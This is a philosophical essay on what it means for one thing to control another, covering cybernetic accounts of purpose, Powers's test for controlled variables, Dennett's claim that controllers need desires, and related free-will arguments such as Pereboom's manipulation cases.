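Controllability, in the sense used for automata and for Kalman's rooms, is a property of the controlled system and its available inputs. The four-state machine is controllable even when nobody is operating it. Controllability is defined over every pair of states, with no state singled out as the target. The problem of finding a reset sequence also leaves the desired final state unspecified, and Ramadge and Wonham take the specification as given.

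The mathematics requires little of whatever drives the machine, if anything does. A music-box drum with nine pins could press baaabaaab and bring the machine to 0. With four drums, one for each state, the machine could be brought to any state on demand by choosing the right drum. Whatever chooses the drum plays the part of Ashby's controller, and it could be a person or a roulette wheel.

Few people would say that every source of inputs controls the machine. If someone tosses a coin for each input and presses a for heads and b for tails, the machine will almost certainly pass through every state eventually, including any state a bystander names. But the coin doesn't seem to control the machine, because the tosses would be the same whichever state the bystander named. The four drums at least avoid this objection, because their inputs depend on the target. That dependence is a matter of which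 pins press which buttons, and whether control also requires a desire is a further question.

The definitions do not settle whether a controller must have desires. A person who wants the machine in state 2 and presses the right buttons fits them as well as a drum does. When Dennett writes of driving a thing into "whichever state" the controller wants, he adds a condition on the controller, whereas nearly all of the theory's conditions are on the controlled system. No theorem about automata contradicts or supports this addition.

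## Whose target is it? Purpose in machines without desires

Ashby and the automata theorists took the target as given. But engineers and biologists often say that a machine or an animal has a goal of its own, and in 1943 three founders of cybernetics argued that this is literally true of some machines. If they were right, a machine might not need desires to have a target.

### Purpose as negative feedback

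The idea grew out of war work. Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow had tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it, as Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics*. They then worked with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth to classify the behaviour of machines and animals in the same terms.

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) defines behaviour as any change in a thing relative to its surroundings. Behaviour is active if the thing itself supplies the energy, and passive otherwise, as with a thrown stone. Active behaviour is purposeful if an observer can interpret it as directed towards a goal, which the paper defines as a final condition in which the thing reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event.

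"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" denies that every machine is purposeful. A roulette wheel is designed to have no goal. A clock serves its owner's purpose, but its hands do not move toward any final condition. A gun can fire at random as easily as at a target. A torpedo that seeks out a ship, however, has a purpose in its own workings.

In their usage, purposeful behaviour is *teleological* if negative feedback guides it, so that signals from the goal hold back movements that would otherwise overshoot. They compared badly damped feedback to the movements of a patient with cerebellar damage, whose hand swings more and more widely as it brings a glass of water to the mouth. Some teleological behaviour is also predictive. A cat runs towards where the mouse is going to be, while an amoeba follows whatever attracts it. On this scheme, the thermostat and its heater are active, purposeful and teleological,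 but not predictive.

Teleology had a bad reputation because it seemed to let a future event cause a present one. The 1943 paper avoids this problem. The torpedo turns because of the signals reaching it now, and its behaviour can be entirely deterministic.

The paper is less clear about whether purpose always needs feedback. It says that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require it, but it also includes a class of purposeful behaviour without feedback, such as a snake's strike at a frog, which is too fast for the snake to correct by sight. Perhaps the snake needs signals from the frog to aim but not to finish the strike, in which case the strike itself is open-loop control.

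Rosenblueth and colleagues took the notion of purpose from voluntary action. Someone who decides to drink chooses to bring the glass to her mouth but doesn't choose which muscles to contract. Yet their definition of purposeful behaviour doesn't mention choosing or wanting.

### Taylor's objections

In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, the philosopher Richard Taylor (1950) argued that the definitions were far too broad. By these definitions, a perfectly still object "behaves" if the things around it are moving. They also leave "correlation" undefined, and in the ordinary sense any two things are correlated if they stand in some mutual relationship.

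He also doubted that anyone could identify the goal of an inanimate thing without tacitly bringing in human purposes. Every process ends in some condition. A clock that runs down at ten past four has reached a final condition with a definite relation to the time of day, and it is hard to say why stopping then isn't its goal without appealing to what people want from clocks.

In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, their reply to Taylor, Rosenblueth and Wiener remarked that he seemed to object to almost everything in the original paper. They asked readers to imagine a car following a man, first with a person driving and then with a mechanism steering. For someone who studies only behaviour, the two cases are alike.

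In his rejoinder, Taylor defined purposeful behaviour as behaviour that comes from a desire for something still in the future and a belief that the behaviour will help to bring it about. Dennett later put desire into the definition of control in much the same way. Taylor used "desire" and "belief" broadly, however. A man whose chair collapses under him believed that it would hold him, even if he had never thought about the chair, and a desire may be equally tacit. Using the words this broadly makes it harder to say why a torpedo has no beliefs or desires.

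### A ball, a rock and a steam engine

One way to answer the question about the clock is to observe it more than once. If somebody winds it again, it will probably stop at a different time. The philosopher Ernest Nagel proposed two marks of goal-directed behaviour, which Babcock and McShea also use in their theory of agency. *Plasticity* means a thing can reach the same end from different starting points or by different routes. *Persistence* means it stays on course because changes in it make up for disturbances.

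A steam engine's governor is a pair of heavy balls on hinged arms that spin with the engine. When the load drops, the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards, and a linkage narrows the steam valve until the engine slows again. The engine settles at about the same speed whether it starts from rest or from too high a speed.

Whether a falling rock counts as goal-directed depends on what one takes its goal to be. The rock reaches the ground from any height, even in a gust of wind, but the same gust makes it miss a particular spot. If it lands on a ledge, it stays there instead of going around it.

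A ball in a bowl is a harder case. It rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the side and returns there if flicked. It therefore seems to have both marks, although hardly anyone would say it has a goal.

Nagel tried to solve this by requiring that the disturbance and the compensating change be independent of each other, apart from the arrangement that links them. Without the linkage, the engine's valve could be open by any amount at any speed, whereas the ball can't be two centimetres up the side of the bowl without gravity pulling it back. But this difference depends on what one treats as fixed, since someone could reshape the bowl just as someone could unhook the linkage.

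In *Semantic Control Systems* (1995), the systems theorist Cliff Joslyn argued that stability is not enough for control, because nearly everything would then be under control. Without control, a stable state shifts when the conditions that determine it change. If the bowl is tilted, for example, the ball settles at the new lowest point. If something were controlling the ball's position, the ball would stay where it was, even partway up the side. Likewise, a spinning top moves when the table tilts, and a steady boil slows when the heat drops.

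The ball and the engine differ in where the correction gets its energy. Resistance to change is a less reliable test, because a ball in a very steep, narrow bowl hardly moves when the bowl tilts, while a simple governor lets the engine run a little slow under a heavy load. The ball rolls back with the energy that the flick gave it. When the load on the engine rises, the extra push comes from the boiler, and the governor only opens the valve. By the 1943 classification, the ball's return is passive and the engine's is active.

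### Powers's set-point

William Powers, an engineer who spent decades applying control theory to psychology, complained in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems* (1978) that a diagram of Wiener's had misled a generation of life scientists. In it, an arrow labelled "input" enters the control system from outside. The arrow represents the set-point, which Powers called the reference signal, but psychologists mistook it for a stimulus. Engineers draw the set-point as an input because the user of an artificial controller sets it. In a living thing, Powers argued, processes inside the organism set this signal, which he also called a "purpose", and nobody outside can adjust it directly.

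He also held that a control system controls what it senses, not what it does. *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose*, a chapter on his theory, illustrates this with a cruise control set to 65 miles an hour. The device can detect only the car's speed, not hills, headwinds or a trailer. An observer can predict how long a journey will take but not how much fuel the car will use, because the fuel supply has to vary to keep the speed constant.

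This suggests a way to find a system's target from outside. The observer disturbs a variable and works out how much it should change if nothing opposes the disturbance. If it changes much less, the observer checks that the system is responsible, then stops the system from sensing the variable. If the system was controlling the variable, the control should fail.

Powers tried this on people. His subjects watched four cursors move up and down on a screen. A computer disturbed each cursor at random, and the subject had one handle, which moved cursors 1 and 3 in one direction and cursors 2 and 4 in the other. Each subject picked a cursor and held it as steady as possible.

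The table gives made-up readings for two cursors at four moments. Cursor 1's position is its disturbance plus the handle's position, and cursor 2's position is its disturbance minus the handle's position.

| Moment | Handle | Disturbance to 1 | Cursor 1 | Disturbance to 2 | Cursor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −8 | 10 | 2 | 5 | 13 |
| 2 | 4 | −5 | −1 | 10 | 6 |
| 3 | 8 | −10 | −2 | −5 | −13 |
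| 4 | −4 | 5 | 1 | −10 | −6 |

Each column averages zero, so its variance is the average of the squares, which is 40 for the handle and 62.5 for each disturbance. If the handle moved independently of the disturbances, the variances would add, and each cursor would have a variance of about 102.5. Cursor 2 has exactly that variance, but cursor 1 has a variance of only 2.5.

Powers combined the expected and observed variances into a stability factor:

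S = 1 − √(V_exp / V_obs)

For cursor 2, S is 0, which means no control. For cursor 1, it is 1 − √41, or about −5.4. Four readings would be weak evidence, but Powers's computer updated the cursor 60 times a second in runs that typically lasted a minute. The cursors his subjects controlled typically scored between −4 and −9. Control disappeared when he covered the controlled cursor with a strip of cardboard, but not when he covered the others.

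In these experiments, the movements of the handle had almost no correlation with the position of the cursor the subject was controlling, but a correlation of over 0.99 with a disturbance the subject could not see. A psychologist looking for the stimulus that caused the movements would have rejected the cursor's position, although it was the only thing the subject was responding to.

The test can only find variables that the observer thinks to check. In another experiment, Powers asked people to hold steady some aspect of the display other than a single cursor. Some kept cursors 1 and 4 level with each other while both wandered up and down. An observer who checked the cursors one at a time could easily have missed this.

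The ball in the bowl fails the first part of the test, because it moves just as expected once the calculation includes the slope. It might seem to pass if the observer forgets the slope and expects a flick to send the ball across the table. The ball also has no sensor to cover.

Even a clear pass does not show that the system has a separate part that represents the target. In a simple governor, the weight of the balls and the shape of the linkage determine the speed the engine keeps, and there may be no signal that serves as the set-point. Finding a set-point would still leave open whether it amounts to a desire.

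### The empty mousehole

A cat may wait at a mousehole when there is no mouse inside. Philosophers usually credit this problem of the missing goal object to Israel Scheffler, who discussed it in 1959. The 1943 paper defines a goal as a relation to another object, and in its account signals from the goal guide the behaviour. An absent mouse cannot stand in that relation or send signals.

If the cat's goal is to be near the hole, it has already succeeded. Earlier occasions when such waiting ended with a mouse can't explain the goal either if this is the cat's first hunt, as it may be.

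An internal set-point makes the problem easier, because something in the cat can stand for a caught mouse even when there is no mouse to catch. Similarly, a thermostat with a broken heater keeps its setting in a room that never gets warm. But Powers's test does not settle what the cat is waiting for. If someone carries the cat away and it comes back, this suggests that it is controlling its distance from the hole. To find out whether it is after a mouse, one would have to put a mouse somewhere else or look inside the cat.

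### Where a target can come from

A machine's set-point may be a person's choice. The designer of a governor fixes the engine's speed by choosing the weights and the linkage. The designer of a thermostat provides a range of settings, and the user picks one. Joslyn regards the goals of such devices as their designers' goals, and calls the thermostat an extension of the designer's mental world. That seems to understate the user's role, since the user may choose a temperature that the designer never thought about.

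People can receive targets from others too, but they need not adopt them. Powers noted that a subject told to keep a cursor on a mark may hold it a little above the mark. This is an error by the experimenter's standard but not by the subject's. The experimenter can only stop and persuade the subject to aim elsewhere. *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose* makes the same point with a driver who speeds up to annoy the passenger who asked him to slow down.

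The line between living and artificial controllers is less sharp than this suggests. In a fever, substances from an infection can lead the brain to raise the temperature that the body defends. Powers could reply that these substances act through the body's own processes, and that nobody is turning a dial. But a thermostat that lowers its set-point at eleven every night also does so by an internal process.

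No designer or user set the body's normal temperature. Natural selection explains it, because ancestors that kept to roughly this temperature left more descendants. A target may also come from what an organism needs to survive. Ashby used the term *essential variables* for those, such as body temperature, that must stay within limits for an organism to live. Natural selection can explain some behavior that the organism's own survival cannot, such as a Pacific salmon's persistence in swimming upstream to spawn, after which it dies.

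Survival can also require something that the organism barely monitors. People need oxygen, but the urge to breathe depends mostly on carbon dioxide, so someone who breathes pure nitrogen can pass out without feeling short of breath. Judged by what survival requires, the target is an adequate supply of oxygen, even though the body mainly regulates carbon dioxide.

Finally, a target may exist only in an observer's description. Virgo and colleagues, for example, allow an observer to say that a thermostat wants the room between 10 and 30 degrees. Powers's method leaves the observer less freedom. The room does stay within that range, but the heater comes on at 19 and goes off at 21 however the observer describes the thermostat.

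The observer cannot tell from any of this who chose the set-point. Two identical thermostats, one set by its owner and the other by the factory, will respond to an open window in the same way.

Sometimes one can learn a system's goal by asking it. The cyberneticist Gordon Pask contrasted systems whose goal is built in, which he called taciturn, with "language-oriented" systems, which can adopt a goal when told to and can say what their goal is. A torpedo is taciturn, so anyone who wants to know its goal must watch it or consult its makers. Powers's subjects could have told him which cursor they were holding without first studying their own movements. Taylor had likewise pointed out that people don't have to observe their own behaviour to know their purposes.

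Being open to instruction doesn't obviously require desires. A lift accepts an order for the fifth floor and may show a "5" on its way there. Pask had richer exchanges in mind, but it is hard to say how much richer they must be before the goal belongs to the system rather than to the person giving the orders.

### Rules and physical laws

Joslyn adds a different kind of condition. A controller's actions must be appropriate, and he argues that they are appropriate because of a rule that could have been different, not because of physical law alone.

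Joslyn's example is a simple organism in the sea, with warm water above it and cold water below. It can register "too hot", "too cold" or "just right", and it can go up, go down or do nothing. A rule assigns one of these three actions to each of the three conditions, so there are 3³ = 27 possible rules. Only three work. All three send the organism down when it is too hot and up when it is too cold, and they differ only in what it does when the temperature is just right. Narrowing 27 rules to 3 takes log₂(27/3), or about 3.17 bits of information. He says natural selection supplies this information to an organism, and a human maker supplies it to a machine.

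The laws of physics permit rules that fail to regulate as well as rules that succeed. An electrician could wire a thermostat backwards, so that it turns the heater on when the room is too hot and makes the room even hotter.

But this doesn't separate the thermostat from the ball in the bowl, because the bowl could also have had a different shape. An upside-down bowl would send the ball away from the middle. Joslyn has to exclude the ball for the reason he gave earlier, that nothing keeps it in place when the bowl tilts.

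He describes a rule as depending on selection by an agent, and proposes that every controller is either alive or made by something alive. As support, he notes that nobody has found a counterexample on Earth. If he is right, there may be a desire somewhere in the history of every thermostat. But the rule in Joslyn's organism in the sea comes from natural selection, which has no desires.

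## Dennett's definition and his argument for desires

Unlike Joslyn, who looked for a desire somewhere in the history of every controller, Dennett looked for one in the controller itself. In the third chapter of *Elbow Room* (1984), he proposed in substance that A controls B if and only if A can drive B into whichever state in B's normal range A wants B to be in. He concluded that a controller's states must include desires, or something "like" desires, about the states of something else.

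Dennett's definition is close to what automata theorists mean by controllability, except that B need only be able to reach every state in a certain range. Dennett adds an A that drives B, and a want that determines which state B should go to.

### The clauses of the definition

"Can drive" concerns what A is able to do, whether or not A does it. A householder who leaves the dial alone all winter still controls the temperature. But determinism may seem to imply that nobody can do anything except what they actually do. McCarthy (1989), in *Review of three books by Daniel Dennett*, avoids this problem by replacing an automaton's actual outputs with signals from outside and asking what those signals could bring about. He wanted robots to reason about themselves in this way. A robot that has to paint a ceiling and a stepladder should conclude that it can paint either first, then choose the ceiling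 to keep paint off its feet. It shouldn't reason that, because it is deterministic, it will do whatever it is fated to do. McCarthy complained that Dennett never got this concrete.

Ability also comes in degrees. *The contours of control* compares two darts players, a professional called Bill and an amateur called Torrey, who both intend to hit the triple twenty. Torrey may hit it with a lucky throw, but Bill has more control because practice has given him more and subtler ways to carry out the intention. Babcock and McShea report that Dennett held control is never complete, and they add that a minivan gives its driver less control than a Porsche does.

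The phrase "normal range" keeps the definition from being too strict. A driver controls her car even though she can't make it fly. Magill (1997), in *Freedom and Experience*, takes a similar view of freedom of action. People aren't unfree just because they can't perform miracles, and a country that gives nuclear inspectors freedom of action hasn't given them permission to blow up the reactors. But B's normal range can't be whatever A can currently bring about. If it were, a driver whose steering had jammed would still have perfect control of her car, even though it could only go straight. Something else has to set the range, such as what cars of that kind do when they work.

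The word "whichever" means that one lucky match between what A wants and what B does isn't enough for control. Someone who can only turn a tap full on doesn't control the flow of water, even when she wants it full on. A's desire selects one state from B's range. Dennett also allows for something "like" a desire, so a state can do this without being a desire in the full sense, and it matters a good deal how similar to a desire it must be.

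### The argument in steps

Dennett's reasoning, applied to the worry about free will, comes to this:

1. If A controls B, then A can drive B into whichever of its normal states A wants it to be in.
2. A can do that only if A has wants, or something like wants, about B's states.
3. So whatever controls something has wants, or something like them.
4. The past and nature have no wants, nor anything like them.
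5. So neither the past nor nature controls us.

Step 1 is half of the definition, and most people would accept step 4 if we leave aside a purposeful creator. The remaining step, step 2, is not a truism, though it looks like one.

The obvious reading of the definition is that A controls B if, for every state s in B's normal range, if A wants B to be in s, then A can put B in s. Dennett plainly didn't mean this, because it implies that a doorstop controls the solar system. A doorstop has no wants, so there is no state that it wants the solar system to be in but can't bring about.

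Adding that A must have at least one want about B would exclude the doorstop and make step 2 true, but only by assuming what the argument was supposed to show. Alternatively, the definition could be read as a conditional: for every s, if A wanted B to be in s, B would go into s. This fits ordinary cases better. A householder who is so comfortable that she has no wishes about the temperature still controls it, because the room would get warmer if she wanted it to. But the definition then no longer requires A to actually want anything. It only links states A might be in to states B would then go into, and it isn't obvious that those states of A have to be wants.

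### A target that can be set

Suppose that A controls B if and only if, for every state s in B's normal range, B would go into s if A were set to s. A thermostat with a dial and a strong enough heater passes this test for the temperatures on the dial. The four music-box drums that bring the machine on the circle to any chosen state also pass, if there is a way to select a drum. A coin that decides each input fails, because nobody can set it to state 2. The householder passes, since wanting the room at 22 degrees is one way of being set to 22 degrees.

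This reading also explains why Dennett's version sounds right. Something has to determine which state in the range is selected, and in the first examples that come to mind, such as a person steering a car, it is a desire.

A defender of Dennett could reply that any setting that does this is "like" a desire. The two readings would then give the same result in every case and step 2 would be true, but it would mean only that a controller must have a target. If being like a desire takes more than that, step 2 needs an argument that the definition alone doesn't supply.

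*Physical limits of inference* (2007) gives a formal definition of control in a similar spirit. A device has a setting X and gives an answer Y, which is either yes or no. Let Γ be whatever is to be controlled, such as the temperature of a room. The device controls Γ if, for every question f of the form "Does Γ have this value?" and for either answer b, there is a setting x such that

X = x ⇒ Y = f(Γ) = b.

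In words, some setting guarantees both that b is the true answer and that the device gives it. Neither this notion nor a weaker one, *semi-control*, involves a desire. Semi-control requires only that for each value of Γ some setting forces Γ to take that value, whatever the device answers.

One theorem about these devices is that none can control itself, because each is required to answer truly. If Γ is the device's own answer, one of the questions is "Is your answer no?", and neither yes nor no is a true answer. A person who stops herself from taking a biscuit doesn't have to meet that requirement, so the theorem doesn't rule out the kind of self-control that Dennett's chapter discusses.

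### Two hard cases

A thermostat that its manufacturer has sealed at 20 degrees can't be set to any other temperature. On the settable reading, it therefore regulates the room's temperature but does not control it. Ashby used the two words in the same way. Dennett's definition may give a different answer. If the fixed set-point is something like a desire for 20 degrees, the thermostat can bring the room to whichever temperature it wants, because 20 degrees is the only temperature it ever wants.

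Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, would side with the settable reading. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are "not a foregone conclusion" and to achieve them reliably. A goal-setter must also be able to change its goals along the way. They call whatever sets the goals an entity and whatever the entity uses to achieve them a system, so the sealed thermostat would be part of somebody's system. Unlike Dennett, they are defining being in control, which need not mean controlling a particular thing. But they treat goals as desires for states of the world.

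I doubt the sealed thermostat helps us decide whether a controller must have desires. It differs from an ordinary thermostat only in lacking a dial, and adding a dial to a device doesn't obviously give it a desire.

The other hard case is someone who wants only what happens anyway. In Saint-Exupéry's *The Little Prince*, a king who claims to rule the stars agrees to order a sunset, but says he will wait until conditions are favourable, at about twenty to eight that evening. He will get the sunset he wants every night. By McCarthy's definition of "can", the king can produce it, because the definition requires only that some sequence of signals from him would be followed by a sunset at the right time, and a sunset would follow any sequence.

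The king does not meet the what-if version of Dennett's definition, because the sun would not stay up if he wanted it to. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) offers a related test for mental states that explain actions. It requires that the person would not perform the action without the mental state, and that she would perform it if she had that state in other similar circumstances. The king's case fails the first condition, because the sun would set without his order. Chin and colleagues exclude him with their phrase about foregone conclusions.

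The Stoics are an awkward comparison for the king. Magill remarks that on their view one might free a prisoner either by letting him out or by giving him a copy of Epictetus, who taught people to accept what they cannot change. Even if the book makes the prisoner free, it gives him no control over the door.

The test of whether a want makes a difference can be too strict, though. Suppose a learner driver turns left in a car with dual controls, and her instructor would have turned it left if she hadn't. The car would have gone the same way without her wanting it to, yet she is steering. The test gives the right answer only if we ask what would have happened with the instructor's controls disconnected.

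None of this is specific to desires. A thermostat with a broken heater, set to 12 degrees in a cellar that is always at 12 degrees, is in the same position as the king.

### Causing without controlling

A more serious problem with the settable reading is that almost anything can count as a setting. *Physical limits of inference* shows that a device semi-controls Γ whenever its settings are detailed enough to fix Γ's value. If sunshine fixes a room's temperature, the sunshine semi-controls that temperature.

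If determinism is true, and the "setting" is the complete state of the world at the start of 1800, then the setting and the laws of nature together fix what a woman had for breakfast today. Any other breakfast she might have had would have followed from some other possible state of the world in 1800. So the past semi-controls her breakfast, which is the kind of conclusion Dennett wanted to avoid. Anyone who removes wants from the definition needs another way to rule out the past as a controller.

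The example of the thrown dice suggests how. Some possible movement of the hand would give a double six, so in McCarthy's sense the thrower can throw one. But wanting a double six doesn't lead her to make the right movement, because she can't tell it from countless others that feel the same. She causes the result, but no state in her both represents a double six and brings one about. A cheat who has learned to slide the dice across the table does have such a state.

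A guided missile also differs from a bullet in that it can correct its course in flight. Suppose a gust pushes each of them 64 centimetres off line, and the missile still has time for six corrections, each of which halves the remaining error. The bullet lands 64 centimetres from the mark and the missile 1 centimetre from it. The marksman could do nothing about the gust. On a still day he can put a bullet wherever he likes, so by Dennett's 1984 definition he controls where it lands. He exercises that control by aiming, and it ends when he pulls the trigger.

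*Laws, Causation and Dynamics at Different Levels* (2014) quotes the cosmologist George Ellis, who put the difference in terms of what determines the outcome. In feedback control, he wrote, the goals determine it, and the initial conditions do not. The paper represents perfect control as a constant function, which takes every possible starting state s to the same desired state C\*:

T(s) = C\* for every s.

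The nine inputs that reset the machine on the circle have this form. A controller with a fixed target has one such function, and a controller with a settable target has one for each state it can be set to. The bullet's flight is different, because a change in the wind or the aim changes where the bullet lands.

Ellis's contrast is between the target and the starting state of the thing being steered. It doesn't require the target to be uncaused, so it can hold in a deterministic world, where the missile's target is itself a result of how things were long ago.

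We can now rule out the complete state of the world in 1800 as a controller without mentioning wants. Suppose the woman wanted porridge and had it. If the milk had run out, she would have gone to the shop, because something in her represented porridge and would have adjusted what she did. Nothing in the world of 1800 represented her porridge. That world also could not have corrected for the missing milk, because a complete state of a deterministic world already includes the causes of every later shortage, so there are no disturbances outside it to correct.

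Steps 4 and 5 therefore still hold if we replace "wants" in both the definition and the argument with "a target that it can steer towards". Dennett can reach his conclusion about the past without showing that controllers have desires.

### Nature as a supposed controller

The same goes for nature, although it can still deprive people of control even if it controls nobody. Babcock and McShea describe a swimmer whom a rip current carries out to sea however hard she swims. She has lost control of where she is going. The current hasn't gained that control by Dennett's definition, because it has no desire about where she ends up, or by the amended definition, because it isn't steering her towards any particular place. Chin and colleagues make the general point that people can lose control without anything else gaining it.

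Natural selection looks more like a controller than a current does, because it removes some things and leaves others. *Laws, Causation and Dynamics at Different Levels* distinguishes perfect control from *culling*, which discards everything that is not in the desired state, as a baker might throw away every loaf of the wrong weight. But selection has no standard set in advance, as the baker does when she has a weight in mind before she looks at the loaves. What survives depends on the surroundings, and if they change, nothing acts to bring the old result back.

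### Would a blind process leave anyone freer?

Many incompatibilists, who hold that free will and determinism cannot both be real, would grant all this but deny that it helps. The philosopher Derk Pereboom gave the best-known version of this reply in *Living Without Free Will* (2001). He imagined a Professor Plum who murders someone for personal gain. Plum reasons about the murder beforehand and acts on desires he endorses. In one version, neuroscientists produce his selfish reasoning directly, by radio. In another, they programmed him at the start of his life and then left him alone. In a third, strict training by his family and community made him what he is, and in the last he is an ordinary man in a deterministic world.

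Pereboom thinks that Plum is not responsible when the neuroscientists manipulate him by radio, and that no difference between one case and the next is big enough to make him responsible. He argues that the best explanation is that factors beyond Plum's control determine what he does in every case. To answer the objection that the neuroscientists' intentions are what matter, he replaces the neuroscientists with a machine that formed by chance. If the machine has the same effects on Plum's brain, Plum seems no more responsible than before.

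This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks that the absence of a controller is enough for freedom. It suggests that people who say "the past controls us" are using the wrong word, but that their worry remains when the word is corrected. It doesn't show that the past controls Plum. Peter van Inwagen made a similar complaint in his 1988 review of *Elbow Room*, writing that the book didn't address whether people can be accountable for acts that follow from the laws of nature and the remote past.

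One answer from compatibilists, who think free will and determinism can go together, is that a manipulator, unlike a blind cause, takes away what *Group agents, moral competence and duty-bearers* calls *negative control*. A person has negative control over her goals if no other agent has the power to decide arbitrarily what they will be. A manipulator needn't use that power to take away her negative control. While he has it, he either forces her to intend something else or allows her to intend what she does, much as the driving instructor allows the learner to steer.

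Dennett (2019), in *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom*, makes a similar point about puppets. He quotes the writer Sam Harris's remark that a puppet is free as long as he loves his strings, and agrees with it, provided that loving one's strings includes protecting them from people who would use them. He says this protection requires keeping one's thinking private, but not being unpredictable in principle. The past is no threat of this kind, because it can't learn what anyone is thinking and take advantage of it.

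This explains why people have more reason to fear manipulators than causes. But the machine that formed by chance isn't an agent either, so if Plum is not responsible in that case, the lack of negative control can't be the reason.

Magill tries to correct the picture of the past pushing people from behind. He holds that free will is the ability to do what one really wants because one really wants it. If one choice is right and reasonable given what a person really wants, being able to make the wrong choice instead would not make her freer. It may still seem a coincidence that her choice was reasonable, since the past and the laws of nature would have produced it anyway. Magill replies that it is largely a coincidence that anyone is born and learns to reason, but once someone can reason, reason is among the things that determine her choices, and the picture of the past pushing her leaves it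 out.

That seems right about ordinary choices. But Plum also reasons in every case, because Pereboom built that in. If reasoning is enough to make the ordinary Plum free, it is hard to see why it isn't enough for the Plum whom neuroscientists programmed at birth. Magill also admits that his account doesn't fully capture the idea that free actions must ultimately be one's own doing.

Some compatibilists accept the consequence. Michael McKenna argues that we can take Pereboom's cases in the opposite order, beginning with the ordinary man. If it isn't clear that the ordinary man lacks responsibility, and each case is relevantly like the next, then it isn't clear that the manipulated Plum lacks it. Which case to start with depends on which one we are surer about, and a definition of control won't settle that.

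### Dennett's later wording

In lectures in 2019 and 2020, Dennett described a controller as "an agent of sorts designed to control a process" and said that it needs feedback about the process. The phrase can't define control by itself because it contains the word "control", so the definition depends mostly on the requirement of feedback.

The later wording suits the argument that the past is not a controller very well. The past is over, so it gets no information about how things are going now and cannot respond, and we can see this without asking whether it has desires.

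But the requirement of feedback excludes some cases that count as control under the 1984 definition. An operator who presses the nine reset buttons, and then up to three more, can bring the machine on the circle to whichever state she wants without seeing it. She controls it under the 1984 definition but not under the later one. Similarly, if the neuroscientists who programmed Plum at birth could have given him any character they liked, they controlled him by the earlier standard, but not by the later one if they never checked on him afterwards. People who think those neuroscientists controlled Plum's whole life will find the later standard too narrow. Dennett could say that they made him what he is and then let go, as the marksman does.

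"Designed" is also a new condition. Dennett counts evolution as a source of design, and a review of his 2003 book *Freedom Evolves* describes his evolutionary explanations of freedom and moral responsibility. A body that regulates its own temperature can therefore qualify as a controller, although no engineer planned it. Pereboom's accidental machine can't qualify, even if it watches Plum closely and corrects him whenever he wavers. Under the 1984 definition, the machine could be a controller if it had something like desires about what Plum does.

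"An agent of sorts" is about as vague as "something like desires". If it means anything that works towards a target, the later wording requires less of a controller's mind than most readers would take "wants" to require, and a thermostat qualifies without any argument about what it wants. If an agent must have something like desires, the later wording keeps the old requirement.

Suppose a pilot hands control of a drone to the drone itself in stages, first the altitude, then the route, and finally the choice of destination. If working towards a target is enough to make something an agent of sorts, the drone is one as soon as it holds its own altitude. At each stage it takes over some of the sensing and correcting that the pilot used to do. At the last stage it also chooses the target, and it becomes hard to describe what the drone is doing without a word like "want".

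## What would count as a desire in a controller

Dennett's condition covers both the drone that holds its own altitude and the one that picks its own destination, if something "like" a desire need only resemble one slightly. On a thin reading, any state that sets a target is enough, so a thermostat's dial setting and the weights on a governor both count. It is then true almost by definition that every controller has something like desires. On a thick reading, a desire requires more, perhaps feeling or learning. The claim is then substantial, but thermostats and governors look like counterexamples.

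On a middle reading, a desire would be more than a target and less than a human want. We would still have to decide whether the setting on an ordinary thermostat, with a dial and a strong enough heater, counts as desire-like. If it does, we have to explain what more there is to it than fixing a target. If it doesn't, Dennett has to deny that the thermostat controls the room. He could do that, since Ashby also reserved the word "controller" for whoever sets the dial, though for a reason unrelated to desires.

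So a middle reading is useful only if it identifies something that controllers need and a bare target doesn't supply. Theories of desire suggest several candidates.

### Theories of desire

Three cases are useful here: a thermostat, the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*, and a woman who switches on a heater in a cold room. The bacterium swims fairly straight for about a second, tumbles, and sets off in a random new direction. It tumbles less often while the concentration of certain sugars or amino acids is rising, so on average it drifts towards food.

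In *Inquiry* (1984), the philosopher Robert Stalnaker proposed that to want something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. The woman easily fits this definition. She presses the switch because she believes it works the heater, and if someone tells her the heater is unplugged, she will plug it in first.

The thermostat is harder to judge, because nothing in it corresponds to a belief about what the switch does. Suppose an electrician connects it to a cooler by mistake. It still closes the switch when the room is cold, and the room gets colder. Its behaviour fits both the description that it wants 20 degrees and wrongly believes it is working a heater, and the description that it wants the room as far from 20 degrees as possible and knows what it is doing. The woman would settle the matter by turning the cooler off when she got cold.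 The bacterium is like the thermostat, since it never learns that swimming straight on no longer leads to food.

Other philosophers, including Ruth Millikan and David Papineau, explain desires by their biological function. Roughly, a state has the function of producing a result if such states exist today because earlier ones produced it. The bacterium fits this theory fairly well, since the chemical signal that governs its tumbling exists because it led the bacterium's ancestors to food. The theory also allows for failure, but it isn't always clear what counts as failure. In the 1960s the biochemist Julius Adler found that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals that it cannot use as food. When it does so, it has failed if the signal's function is to reach food, but succeeded if the function is to reach molecules of that shape.

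A thermostat has no biological function, so it qualifies as having a desire only if a designer's purpose can stand in for natural selection. Dennett thought it could. He held that we can't say what a machine wants without facts about what its owners want it for, or what an animal wants without facts about what evolution designed it to do.

Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, replied that people attributed thoughts and wants to one another for centuries before anyone had thought of evolutionary theory. He argued that these attributions depend on how an animal does or would behave in various surroundings, whatever its origin. On a strict function theory, Pereboom's machine that formed by chance would have no desires, however steadily it directed Plum toward committing murder. That may be the right way to use the word "desire", but it would be a strange reason to deny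 that the machine controlled him.

Timothy Schroeder's *Three Faces of Desire* (2004) links desire to learning. On his view, to want something is to represent it in a way that makes it a reward, so that getting it triggers a signal that strengthens whatever led to it. The woman qualifies, because the warmth makes her more likely to use the heater next time. The thermostat doesn't learn at all, and although the bacterium's receptors adjust to the concentration around them, this only lets it register the next change and doesn't strengthen any behaviour that worked. Steering doesn't seem to require reward learning, since someone who lost only the capacity to learn from reward could presumably still drive to the station.

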